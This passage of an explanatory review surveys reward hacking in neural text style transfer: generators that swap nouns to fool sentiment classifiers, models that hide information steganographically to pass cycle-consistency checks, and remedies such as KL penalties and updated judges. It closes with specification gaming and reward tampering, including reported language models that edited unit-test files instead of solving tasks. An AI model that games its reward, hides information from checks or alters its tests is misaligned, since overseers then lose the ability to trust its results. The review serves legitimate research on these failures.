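| BLEU | 91.3% | 315 | 59.4 | 81.8 |
| SIM | 94.2% | 292 | 52.6 | 81.6 |

Training on BLEU kept the wording closer to the source, but the two models' outputs had almost equal SIM scores for closeness in meaning. The BLEU version was also less stable in training and more often put a word like "great" at the front. Liu and colleagues suggest it did so because this leaves the source's word sequences intact. They don't count these outputs, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the arithmetic above supports their explanation.

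### Embedding similarity

Liu and colleagues combined SIM with a length penalty:

r = LP^0.25 × SIM, where LP = e^(1 − longer/shorter)

Here "longer" and "shorter" are the lengths of the two sentences. The paper prints the fraction inverted, which would reward a difference in length and is presumably a misprint. The penalty discourages padding and cutting. Adding a stray "great" before a 12-token sentence lowers the reward by about 2%, but replacing one noun with another incurs no penalty because the length stays the same.

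SIM also scored the sentence prefixed with a stray "great" above the genuine edit in all three examples that Liu and colleagues print. The scores were 95.2 and 81.9 for the wedding dress, and 97.5 and 84.9 for a review of the restaurant chain Wendy's. The gap was larger under BLEU in each case, reaching 36 points for the Wendy's review. SIM's smaller gap may be why training on it produced fewer such outputs.

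The worked example with "game" shows why a weight of 20 on SIM may not be enough. Replacing "oven" with "game" raised the logarithm of the classifier's probability by 2.91, and replacing "wonderfully" with "terribly" raised it by 3.00. With the Amazon weight of 2, these gains add 5.8 and 6.0 to the reward. With the simplified word vectors used earlier, changing one word in 12 lowers SIM by 1/12, which subtracts about 1.7 from the reward at a weight of 20. Both edits therefore increase the total reward.

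At a weight of 70, the swap would no longer raise the total reward, but at 72 neither would the honest edit. Real vectors would change these numbers and might reduce the penalty for the honest edit, since words with opposite meanings often have fairly similar vectors. Still, a designer would have to find a weight that stops the swap and allows the honest edit, and that weight would vary from sentence to sentence.

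Liu and colleagues found that other weights gave higher automatic scores, but that higher scores did not always mean better human ratings. So they also read outputs on the development set when choosing the weights.

The classifier reward also had the advantage of giving a signal for each token, while the similarity reward gave only one number per sentence. So the generator could learn directly that "game" raised the classifier's score, but not which word had lowered the similarity.

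More sophisticated similarity measures have weaknesses too. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a translator trained only to raise its score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Its COMET scores stayed high while its BLEU score fell rapidly, because it wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source language. The researchers then rewarded BLEU and COMET together. Combining measures helps when they fail on different outputs, but swapping a single noun may lower both scores only slightly.

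### Recovering the source

Cycle consistency does not compare the output with the source directly. A second pass converts the rewrite back to the original style, and the loss is

−log p(source | rewrite)

This loss tolerates changes of wording better than BLEU does, because a good paraphrase still contains the information needed to reconstruct the source. But it penalizes lost information, so a rewrite can change the meaning with little penalty if the source can still be recovered. In the beef bolognese sentence, for example, a second pass could guess from the other words that "game" had replaced "oven". Liu and colleagues also warn that the link between reconstruction and content preservation can be weak.

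In some systems the loss doesn't correct the first pass directly. In *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (2018), the gradient stops where the first pass picks its words, so training improves the model only through the second pass, where it learns to reconstruct the source from whatever the first pass produced. The researchers still found that the loss greatly improved content preservation, perhaps because the same network performs both passes.

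The clearest example of models exploiting cycle consistency comes from images. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. The reconstructed photographs included details that weren't visible in the maps, such as black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid gray.

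The first network had hidden this information in faint variations between neighboring pixels. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it. Chu and colleagues explain that many photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to recover a particular photograph. Sentiment transfer can lose information in a similar way. If "the fries were cold and soggy" becomes "the fries were great", the rewrite doesn't contain the details the second pass needs to restore the original complaint.

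Word probabilities can vary imperceptibly, as pixels can, although words themselves cannot. Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to write short summaries from which a second network had to recover the source text. When they gave the second network the generator's word probabilities instead of the words it chose, the generator stored information about the source in those probabilities, and it was then difficult to sample meaningful sentences from them.

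Wang and Lee mention this only in a footnote, without figures. They switched to sampled words. They also trained a discriminator to tell the summaries from human-written sentences, because a summary made of real words might still be readable only by the second network. The same risk applies to style-transfer systems that feed averaged word vectors into the second pass.

Two networks can also develop a private code made of ordinary words. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one. They trained both together, rewarding the first when the second gave a high probability to the correct German translation. The chain isn't strictly a cycle, because it doesn't return to the original French, but it has the same weakness, which is that the English in the middle only has to be useful to the next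 model.

The BLEU score of the German output rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score of the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the second translator had already raised the German score to 22.37, so most of the improvement in German did not require the English to get worse.

The models also changed the meaning of a noun. For a photo caption about a child sitting on a rock, the first translator wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second correctly wrote the German for "a child sits on a rock". One trained model used "punk" in 15 of 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". The training data never linked the two words, so the translators must have developed this code during joint training. No classifier rewarded "punk", but the example shows that a second model can recover the right noun from the wrong one.

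Lee and colleagues then added a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability. The BLEU score of the English recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the language model's training data, but some swaps remained. When they also added a reward for English that matched the photograph, they saw no more swaps. A well-formed sentence about the wrong thing can still earn a fluency reward, but the photograph provided evidence about the content that did not come from either translator.

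Cycle consistency does not always lead to such codes. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) rewarded pretrained models for recovering an English sentence after translating it into another language and back. They checked the intermediate translations separately in case these became nonsensical. The translations moved closer to human references in all six languages and for both model sizes, and a separate language model assigned them higher probability in five of the six languages. Training also used a KL penalty and had no competing reward from a style classifier, so the result may not carry over to style transfer.

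### Adding rewards or requiring a pass

When the content and style rewards are combined in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in style can make up for a loss of content. For Yelp reviews, Gu and colleagues weight the classifier's probability by 0.5 and similarity to the source by 0.2, so raising the probability by 0.4 adds 0.2 to the reward, the most the content term can contribute.

Their similarity score also does not penalize leaving out part of the source. It matches each word of the output with the most similar word in the source, but does not check that every source word has a match in the output. Their results show no sign that the system abandoned its sources, but the formula would allow it.

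The alternative is a gate, which sets the reward to zero unless the output passes a content test. No gain in style can then make up for a failed test. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* uses a gate for its speech model, with a limit of 20% on the speech recognizer's character error rate. Within that limit, the reward is

style score − 10 × error rate

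A version trained without any content term had an error rate of 61%, compared with 1.1% for the full system, and added repetitive sounds to the ends of utterances. It had the highest style score of all the systems, but people rated its style at only 1.1 on a scale from 0.5 to 5, compared with 3.6 for the full system.

The researchers removed the gate and the ordinary penalty together, so this comparison doesn't show that the gate was necessary. The garbled speech gained only about 0.05 points on the style score, while the ordinary penalty would have subtracted about 6. Judging by these averages, a weighted sum alone would have prevented this failure.

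Reward gates in text generation often check something simpler than meaning. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) trains a model to write Thai from Chinese sources. It sets the reward to zero unless the output is mostly Thai, with no Chinese characters and little Latin script. A separate judge model then scores whether the output fits the source.

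*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* trains a story generator on a weighted sum of rewards. A story gets no completeness reward unless it ends with "THE END". But this reward has a weight of only 0.1, so a high style score can easily make up for losing it.

Designers can also apply a threshold to the similarity score. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives no reward when the similarity s is at or below a threshold τ, and a reward of (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. With a threshold of 0.8, a fall in similarity from 1 to 0.9 halves the reward. This penalizes small losses of similarity more heavily, whether they come from honest edits or swaps. In style transfer, a separate style reward would remain even when the similarity reward was zero, so the threshold isn't a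 full gate.

A strict gate can also slow learning. Attia and Fikri point out that GRPO learns from differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt, so it learns nothing from the reward when they all score the same. If every sampled rewrite fails the gate, the generator can't learn which one came closest.

### Training without a classifier reward

Krishna and colleagues took the classifier out of training altogether. Their system, STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), works in three steps:

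1. A paraphrasing model rewords the sentences of each style, which removes much of the style.
2. For each style, another model learns to turn the paraphrases back into the original sentences.
3. To transfer a new sentence, the system paraphrases it and passes the result to the model for the target style.

The paraphrasing model was trained on 75,000 sentence pairs with similar meanings but very different wording and word order. In a test with 11 styles, a classifier identified the style of 88.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of their paraphrases.

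The models in the second step learn by imitation. Each paraphrase is paired with the sentence it was made from, and both normally mention the same things, so copying a noun is usually the best prediction. The models get no extra reward for using a word that a classifier associates with the target style.

STRAP preserved content much better than the two earlier systems, UNMT and DLSM. People accepted 76.0% of its formality rewrites as paraphrases of the source, more than three times the share for either earlier system. Its sentence-level score J for formality was 45.5, more than double theirs. For rewriting to and from Shakespeare's English, STRAP scored 34.7, UNMT 14.6 and DLSM 16.3.

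Much of this lead came from pretraining. STRAP was built on GPT-2, and when Krishna and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with small recurrent networks without pretraining, J fell to 23.1 for formality and 13.6 for Shakespeare. The Shakespeare score was lower than that of either earlier system. The comparison therefore does not show how much STRAP gained by avoiding a classifier reward.

The method's transfer accuracy for formality was 67.7%, about ten points below that of the earlier systems. More varied sampling raised accuracy to 76.8% but lowered the similarity score from 72.5 to 62.9. The paraphrasing step can also lose information. In one case, it turned a machine made of "little straws of carbon" into one "made of straw".

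Some of STRAP's errors resemble content-word swaps. When it rewrote a remark about classes "at uh Ray Hubbard" in Shakespearean style, it said they were "at the house of the Dukedom". Krishna and colleagues attribute such inventions to the model following the typical language of the target style. Removing the classifier reward takes away an incentive for swaps, but a model can still substitute words common in its training data.

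STRAP's largest limitation is that it can't change sentiment, because a good paraphrase of a complaint is still a complaint. Krishna and colleagues treat sentiment transfer as a different task, which they call attribute transfer, and did not test STRAP on it. The Amazon task, where the noun swaps are best documented, is therefore outside STRAP's scope.

### How much a swapped noun costs

The table compares two ways of making the sentence about beef bolognese negative. The BLEU scores count the final period as a token, the SIM scores use the same simplified vectors as above, and the error rates count changed characters.

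| Edit | BLEU with source | Estimated SIM with source | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "oven" to "game" | 76 | 0.92 | 6% |
| "wonderfully" to "terribly" | 84 | 0.92 | 11% |

BLEU scores the honest edit higher here, but only because "wonderfully" comes near the end of the sentence. In the review that told customers not to waste money on jeans, the product comes last, and changing "jeans" gives a BLEU score of 81, while changing "waste" gives 74. BLEU's protection therefore depends on word order, and BLEU also encourages stray words at the front. SIM does not depend on word order, but it gives almost no protection against a single swap, as the Amazon results confirm.

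A gate with the speech model's 20% limit would accept both edits. Tightening the limit would reject the legitimate edit first, because "wonderfully" is longer than "oven". A gate can prevent a complete loss of content, but it can stop a noun swap only if its test distinguishes the swap from a legitimate edit.

Cycle consistency probably gives partial protection. If a generator turned ovens, jeans and many other products into "game", the second pass would often have too little information to recover the original word. It could still recover the word if the context revealed it or the two passes had developed a code for it. The Amazon experiment doesn't settle this, because Liu and colleagues dropped the cycle-consistency loss before the stage in which the generator learned the swaps.

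STRAP offers the best protection for formality and authors' styles, but none for sentiment. For sentiment, a content reward has to preserve the product while letting the opinion change. Tian and colleagues used a simple noun-preserving term, which penalizes changes involving nouns such as "game" but allows those involving adverbs such as "terribly". However, it also discourages legitimate changes when a noun expresses the opinion, such as turning "a disaster" into "a bargain".

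## Does updating the classifier or restraining the generator stop it?

A content reward discourages the generator from exploiting the classifier's mistakes but doesn't correct them. Designers can also correct the classifier while the generator trains, or limit how far the generator can move from ordinary text. Both approaches have reduced exploits, but neither reliably prevents fluent content-word swaps.

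### How an updated classifier withdraws the reward

On the Amazon reviews, Liu and colleagues trained the style classifier against the generator. This classifier takes a sentence together with a label and estimates how well the two fit. For the label "negative", it learns from three kinds of example:

1. Real negative reviews, which should get a high score.
2. Real positive reviews, which should get a low score.
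3. The generator's own attempts at negative reviews, which should also get a low score.

A frozen classifier has learned only from real reviews. If the classifier is instead updated on the generator's output as well, the sentence about beef bolognese "in the game" becomes a counterexample as soon as the generator writes it, and the next update lowers the score of similar sentences.

Let n(y), p(y) and g(y) be the frequencies of a text y among real negative reviews, real positive reviews and the generator's attempts. If all three kinds of example have equal weight, the best-fitting classifier gives y the score

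f(negative | y) = n(y) / (n(y) + p(y) + g(y))

Text that the generator writes often and real negative reviewers never write therefore ends up with a score near zero.

The word counts show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the classifier checks only whether a sentence contains "game". The word occurs about 2.7 times per 100 real negative sentences and 0.02 times per 100 real positive ones, so its score based on real sentences alone is 99%. The exploiting generator wrote "game" about 58 times per 100 rewrites. Including these rewrites lowers the score to 2.7/(2.7 + 0.02 + 58.2), or about 4%.

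In the worked example from earlier sections, replacing "oven" with "game" raised the weighted classifier reward by 5.8 and lowered weighted similarity by about 1.7. If updating the classifier lowers its score for the swap from 87% to 10%, the gain shrinks to 1.5, which is less than the loss in similarity, so the swap no longer raises the total reward.

### What the update left behind

With the updated classifier, the word "game" appeared 26 times in rewrites of 500 positive reviews, down from 291. Transfer accuracy fell by 21 points, but some of those points had come from swaps and had no value.

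The human rewrites contain "game" only once, so 26 is still a lot. The formula may explain why some swaps survive. For a classifier that uses only this word, "game" stops being useful evidence once the generator writes it about 5.4 times per 100 rewrites, or 27 times in 500. The close match with 26 is probably partly luck, because the real classifier uses whole sentences. The same calculation predicts 27 occurrences of "phone" in rewrites of negative reviews, but the generator wrote 45, compared with 6 in the source sentences.

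The updated classifier also failed to stop a swap in the other direction. The word "game" appears ten times in the 500 negative test reviews and ten times in the human rewrites that make them positive, but never in the generator's rewrites. Real positive reviews almost never mention games, so a positive sentence about a game still looks unlike a real positive review. Updating the classifier makes the rewrites more like the real reviews, including their imbalance between products.

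The update also treats good rewrites as counterexamples. By the formula, output that perfectly matched real negative reviews would score only about 50%, because n(y) and g(y) would be equal.

### A separate judge for the stray "great"

Liu and colleagues used the naturalness classifier, or discriminator, to address the stray words on Yelp. It ignores style and only distinguishes real sentences from generated ones. The generator's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its output is real. A stray "great" makes a sentence look positive but also easy to recognize as generated. The researchers found that rewarding low perplexity was not enough by itself.

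With the discriminator and the perplexity reward, deleting the first word of every output lowered transfer accuracy by 6 points, from 94.2% to 88.2%, compared with 37 points without them. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two additions, but it is consistent with Pang and colleagues' expectation that a discriminator would remove bad outputs that are easy to identify.

These results suggest that freezing is only part of the cause. On Amazon, updating the classifier made a large difference. On Yelp, a separate judge removed most of the problem even though the style classifier probably stayed frozen. The generator in *A4NT* still swapped content words although its classifier was not frozen. A frozen classifier seems to cause the most trouble when the generator can easily trigger one of its errors and no other reward penalizes the result.

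### Instability and lost fluency

Researchers have updated the classifier during training since the first neural style transfer systems, and have had difficulty training it for just as long. In 2019, *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* kept training its style classifier on equal numbers of human and generated sentences. The generator still turned a complaint about "crap fries" and hard buns into "Love you fries, burgers , always fun burger , authentic !"

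Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, used a language model of the target style as the judge. They first trained it to give the generator's outputs a low probability, but training was very unstable and often diverged. In a test of decoding a word-substitution cipher, the system reached a BLEU score of 44.2 with the updated judge and 49.3 with a fixed one, so they kept the judge fixed in their remaining experiments.

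Combining the fixed language model with a classifier gave a transfer accuracy of 91.2% for sentiment on Yelp, compared with 87.7% for *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, which used a classifier alone. The perplexity of the positive rewrites was 60.9, compared with 239.8. But a fixed language model also has biases. It favored short sentences, so the researchers fixed the output length. It also favored common words, and a generator trained with the language model alone changed "my goodness it was so gross" to "my food it was so good".

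Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Style Transformer with Energy-based Interpretation*, offer an explanation for the loss of fluency. They studied the co-trained system by Dai and colleagues. They write the classifier's score for a rewrite y as

D = e^(−E(y, target)) / (e^(−E(y, target)) + e^(−E(y, source)))

The energy E(y, style) is low when y is typical of a style, and the researchers treat it as roughly the perplexity of y under that style. The generator can raise D by making the sentence more typical of the target style or less typical of the source style. But positive and negative reviews share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so a sentence very atypical of one is often atypical of both.

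On the Amazon dataset, Dai and colleagues' system produced rewrites with a perplexity of 528, compared with 40 for the source sentences and 47 for human rewrites. In one example, it changed "This item does not provide full coverage as the picture suggests" to "This item does am scratch full retains as the manual magnets".

The formula doesn't depend on updating the classifier, so a frozen one can create the same pressure. Updating the classifier also doesn't always ruin fluency. Liu and colleagues trained a generator with the updated classifier and a fluency reward, and its Amazon rewrites had a perplexity of 205, slightly below the source sentences' 218. These figures can't be compared with Cho and colleagues' because they come from a different language model.

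Cho and colleagues restored fluency by adding a language-model penalty and using BART, a pretrained language model, as generator, classifier and language model. On the Amazon dataset, perplexity fell to 47. On the formality corpus, most of the improvement seems to have come from the pretrained generator. Perplexity was 167 for the older system, 54 with BART used only as the generator, and 34 with all the changes.

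Content preservation on Amazon remained weak. When people compared four systems' rewrites of 20 Amazon sentences, they preferred the new system for content preservation about 21% of the time, less often than they preferred two of the other three. Training also remained somewhat unstable. Longer training did not guarantee better results, so the researchers had to choose carefully which version of the model to keep.

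### New human labels

People can correct the classifier better than an automatic update can. A person who reads the bolognese sentence can label it positive, while the automatic update only marks it as a poor example of a negative review.

Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a reward model trained on human comparisons. In one version, they collected labels only on the original generator's text. In the other, they kept collecting labels on the current generator's text and retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

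Evaluators preferred the two versions equally often for positive story continuations. They preferred the version with new labels 52% of the time for vivid descriptions and about two thirds of the time for summaries. A KL penalty kept the generator close to the original in the story tasks, so the old labels may still have covered most of what it wrote.

Collecting new labels also made the work harder, because labeling, reward model training and generator training had to run together, and an error in one could stop everything. The reward model could also train on poor labels before anyone noticed that a worker was unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, in which designers train the generator against a frozen reward model, collect labels on its new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat.

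Frequent labeling still depends on the labelers' judgment. The summarizers trained with new labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. Pang and colleagues consider repeated labeling effective so far, if designers can pay for enough good labels and enough rounds.

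### What a KL penalty permits

Designers can also leave the reward alone and restrain the generator. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward r:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the input, y the output, π the generator being trained and ρ the fixed reference model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of π from ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of R is highest when

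π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The average of R equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. This divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same, so the best generator is π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

A swap becomes more likely than the unchanged sentence if its gain in reward is greater than

β log(ρ(unchanged) / ρ(swap))

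This threshold is very high for gibberish, because the reference model gives it almost no probability, and low for "this game does the job i need it for", which is ordinary English. The formula has no separate term for meaning, so it discourages a swap only to the extent that the swap has low probability under the reference model.

The bolognese sentence shows what happens as β gets smaller. Suppose the reference model usually copies the source, but gives "terribly" a tenth of the probability of "wonderfully" and "game" a hundredth of the probability of "oven". The reward is the classifier's log odds, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, and the evidence values are those from the earlier example. The generator can make either edit, both or neither.

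| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward | Share with only the honest edit | Share with "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | −2.4 | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 30% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 42% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.6% | 99% |

Weakening the penalty at first makes the honest edit more common. Below some value of β, sentences with both edits become the most common because they have the highest reward. The average reward rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that number would not notice when the rewrites got worse.

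A more plausible swap becomes common sooner. If "game" were only ten times less likely than "oven" under the reference model, "game" would already appear in 54% of rewrites at β = 2, and only 31% would contain just the honest edit.

The result also depends on the choice of reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, which cannot rise above zero, the honest edit alone would still make up about 95% of the original example's rewrites at β = 0.1. The two single edits then get almost the same reward, so the reference model's preference for "terribly" largely determines which one the generator produces. If the reference model preferred the swap, the generator would usually produce that instead.

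In their main sentiment experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10 nats. In the example, a generator that always replaced "oven" with "game" and changed nothing else would have a divergence of only 4.7 nats. The numbers come from different tasks, but they suggest that a limit loose enough to allow useful changes can easily allow a swap too.

### Higher reward, worse text

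Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for a smaller model trained on the sentiment classifier. They estimated the best possible reward at each divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula for π*. After two million training continuations, the generator was still well below this optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. A short training run can therefore make a penalty look safer than it is, because the generator has not yet reached the highest reward the penalty allows.

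Their plot shows the classifier's own score, so it can't show when the text stops improving for a reader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* addressed this by treating one reward model as the truth and training against an imperfect copy of it. The true score rose and then fell as the generator moved away from its starting point, as the share of honest edits does in the table. According to Pang and colleagues' account of that work, a stronger KL penalty changed how quickly training reached a given divergence but did not improve the true score there, so it worked much like stopping earlier.

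Even a large KL penalty did not stop Pang and colleagues' German-to-English translator from becoming repetitive. The translator that overused ellipses also had a KL penalty, and its β of 0.1 was a hundred times the value used for one well-known assistant.

The researchers note that models trained by imitation can give repetitive text a high probability. When ρ does this, staying close to it gives little protection. They add that a KL penalty cannot enforce a condition on the outputs as a group, such as a limit on how many rewrites may mention a game. Designers also need an evaluator other than the training reward to choose β.

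Gromadskii and colleagues' 2026 diffusion model fits this picture, since its regularizer stopped the collapse but not the drift toward extreme reviews.

### Several judges, or better examples

Another option is an ensemble, a group of classifiers that together determine the reward. If the generator earns the reward only when every classifier accepts its output, it can't exploit one classifier's error unless the others share it.

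A small ensemble would probably not have been enough on the Amazon data. FastText accepted 83.2% of the exploiting generator's rewrites and BERT accepted 70.4%, so both must have accepted at least 53.6%. Both can have accepted at most 43.0% of the human rewrites, because fastText accepted no more than that. A rule requiring both classifiers to accept a rewrite would therefore still have ranked the exploiting generator above people, even though the generator had not trained against the pair. The ensemble's members would need different training data, as evaluation classifiers do.

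Designers can also change the training examples so that a misleading cue no longer predicts the label. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot. Part of the chatbot's reward came from a model that judged whether a person or a machine had written a reply. When that model was trained on replies without the surrounding conversation, it relied on stylistic cues, and the chatbot produced replies that seemed human but did not fit what the user had said.

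The researchers then trained the judge on replies in context. They replaced some of the final replies in conversations between people with machine-written ones. They also swapped the users' last messages between conversations but left the replies in place. The same reply then appeared in a context it fitted and in one it didn't, so its wording alone was no longer a reliable cue. Zhang and colleagues report that this made the judge generalize better.

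For product reviews, a similar method would swap product names between reviews and keep the sentiment labels. This should weaken the link between "game" and complaints, but only because designers already know about that link.

### Rewards for passing as human

A broader approach rewards text that a judge cannot tell from a real person's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to imitate particular users in chats and on Reddit. A prompted language model compares each generated reply with the user's real one and gives a score s from 1 to 7. A higher score means that the generated reply seems more likely to be the real one. The reward is

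r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The researchers capped the reward at a score of 5 because a reply that looks much more human than a real one is probably exploiting the judge, as they had seen in preliminary runs. They also penalized replies that were much longer or shorter than the real ones.

In a test, 360 participants tried to pick the real reply from a pair. They picked the generated reply 57% of the time for chats and 50% for Reddit, up from 49% and 41% before reinforcement learning. At 50%, people cannot tell the two apart. The 57% is a little suspicious because the imitation passed for the real user more often than the user did. The imitation may exaggerate the user's habits, though the researchers caution that the human test is reliable only for broad trends.

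Another reward scores the generator's written reasoning by how probable it makes the user's actual reply. The generator cannot change that reply, so it has less to manipulate. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) cites evidence that training on the likelihood of human replies improves prediction of new ones, while optimizing for a language-model judge is prone to reward hacking. But when Wang and colleagues tried a version of the likelihood reward, a separate language model rated the resulting replies as less human than those from their own method.

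*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) uses a frozen judge but trains the generator to imitate another model's text instead of human text. A small model answers questions and earns a reward when a larger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attributes the answers to itself. Nobody tells the small model which answers are correct, but its accuracy rose in all 12 runs, by an average of 5 to 13 percentage points depending on the subject.

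A generator therefore doesn't always game a frozen judge. Here, the judge's reward depended heavily on whether the answer was right. Making a correct answer wrong lowered the reward much more than adding a harmless line at the start.

With GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the method failed on school math problems, one of four subjects. The share of answers that the judge attributed to itself rose from 84.9% to 88.0%, while measured accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. The small model had begun to write its final answers in a mathematical notation that the scoring program did not accept, so some of the rejected answers may have been correct. This was a single training run, but it shows that rewarding a model for seeming like the right author can miss a requirement that the judge does not check.

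### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Exploit it addresses | Evidence | Cost | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated classifier | Overused words such as "game" | Count fell from 291 to 26 (Liu and colleagues) | Less stable training | Some added "phones"; games removed from positive rewrites |
| Naturalness discriminator | Stray "great" at the front | Deleting the first word cost 6 points instead of 37 (Liu and colleagues) | Another model to train | Probably swaps that read naturally |
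| New human labels | Errors that people notice | Helped with summaries, hardly at all with style (Ziegler and colleagues) | Labor and quality control | Labelers' own shortcuts |
| KL penalty | Gibberish | Proper sentences with the penalty, gibberish without it (Ziegler and colleagues) | Less room to improve; β is hard to set | Fluent swaps and repetition |
| Ensemble | Errors that the classifiers do not share | Two Amazon classifiers accepted many of the same bad rewrites | More models to train and run | Correlations in shared training data |
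| Judge trained on exchanged contexts | Cues that designers know about | Reported to generalize better (Zhang and colleagues) | Building the examples | Cues that nobody varied |
| Reward for passing as human | Text that is recognizably artificial | People picked the imitation 50% to 57% of the time (Wang and colleagues) | A large judge model during training | Exaggerated imitation; faults the judge does not check |

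## How does this compare with specification gaming in reinforcement learning?

Years before anyone described the noun swaps, researchers had seen similar exploits in agents that play games or control robots. They call this specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples, including one in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over.

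### The boat race

The classic case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming they would reflect how well the agent raced.

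The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, much as the exploiting generator on Amazon outscored the crowdworkers.

| | Boat race | Noun swaps on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error lies | In a scoring rule that people wrote | In a score that a classifier learned from reviews |
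| What the system can act on | A simulated course with boats and targets | Only the words of its own output |
| How visible the exploit is | Obvious to anyone who watches | Obvious in some sentences, easy to miss in others |
| Whether designers could have written the rule correctly | Probably, by rewarding progress and finishing position | No, because nobody has a complete rule for sentiment |

Someone who read the boat's scoring rule and looked at a map of the targets could have predicted the loop. The classifier has no such rule to read, so finding its mistake requires counting words in the training data or the generator's output. Krakovna and colleagues still count errors in learned rewards as specification gaming. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that hovered between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

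The boat's actions change its position and which targets it can hit next. Pang and colleagues describe text generation in the same formal terms, where the state is the source and the words written so far, and the action is the next word. But a new word changes only the text, so a rewriter can exploit only flaws in the score. It has no physics to exploit, unlike a simulated robot that Krakovna and colleagues mention, which hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.

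A short video is enough to show that the boat is gaming its reward. Gaming is harder to spot in a rewriter's output, because the rewriter handles a different sentence each time and a reader who hasn't seen the source may find nothing odd about "this game does the job i need it for".

The cases also differ in how designers can fix them. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues list two missing conditions: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and the block must be aligned with the blue one. Such conditions are easy to forget but also easy to add later. Designers train a sentiment classifier because they cannot list the conditions, so they have to correct it with different examples.

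### Changing the score itself

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" to mean an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. An agent might change the program that computes its reward, the feedback that trains this program, or the information the program receives. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets players run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

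Neither the boat nor the noun-swapping generator tampered with its reward. The boat collected points under unchanged rules, and the generator could not alter the frozen classifier's parameters.

A co-trained classifier is a less obvious case, because the generator's outputs become part of the classifier's training data. But each update to the generator raises the score from the current classifier and doesn't account for how the outputs will later change that classifier. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for steering those changes. On the Amazon data, the changes worked against the generator by reducing how much "game" raised its score.

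Everitt and colleagues considered the agents of their time mostly incapable of serious tampering, but this is no longer true of language models that can edit files. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two such models on programming tasks and rewarded them for passing unit tests (short programs that check other code). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models learned to edit the test files instead of doing the tasks. A text rewriter could do this only if it had access to the files that produce its score.

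### When are two rewards "hackable"?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that covers both kinds of exploit. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and its expected return J is the reward it collects on average. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

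J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one expected return and lowers the other.

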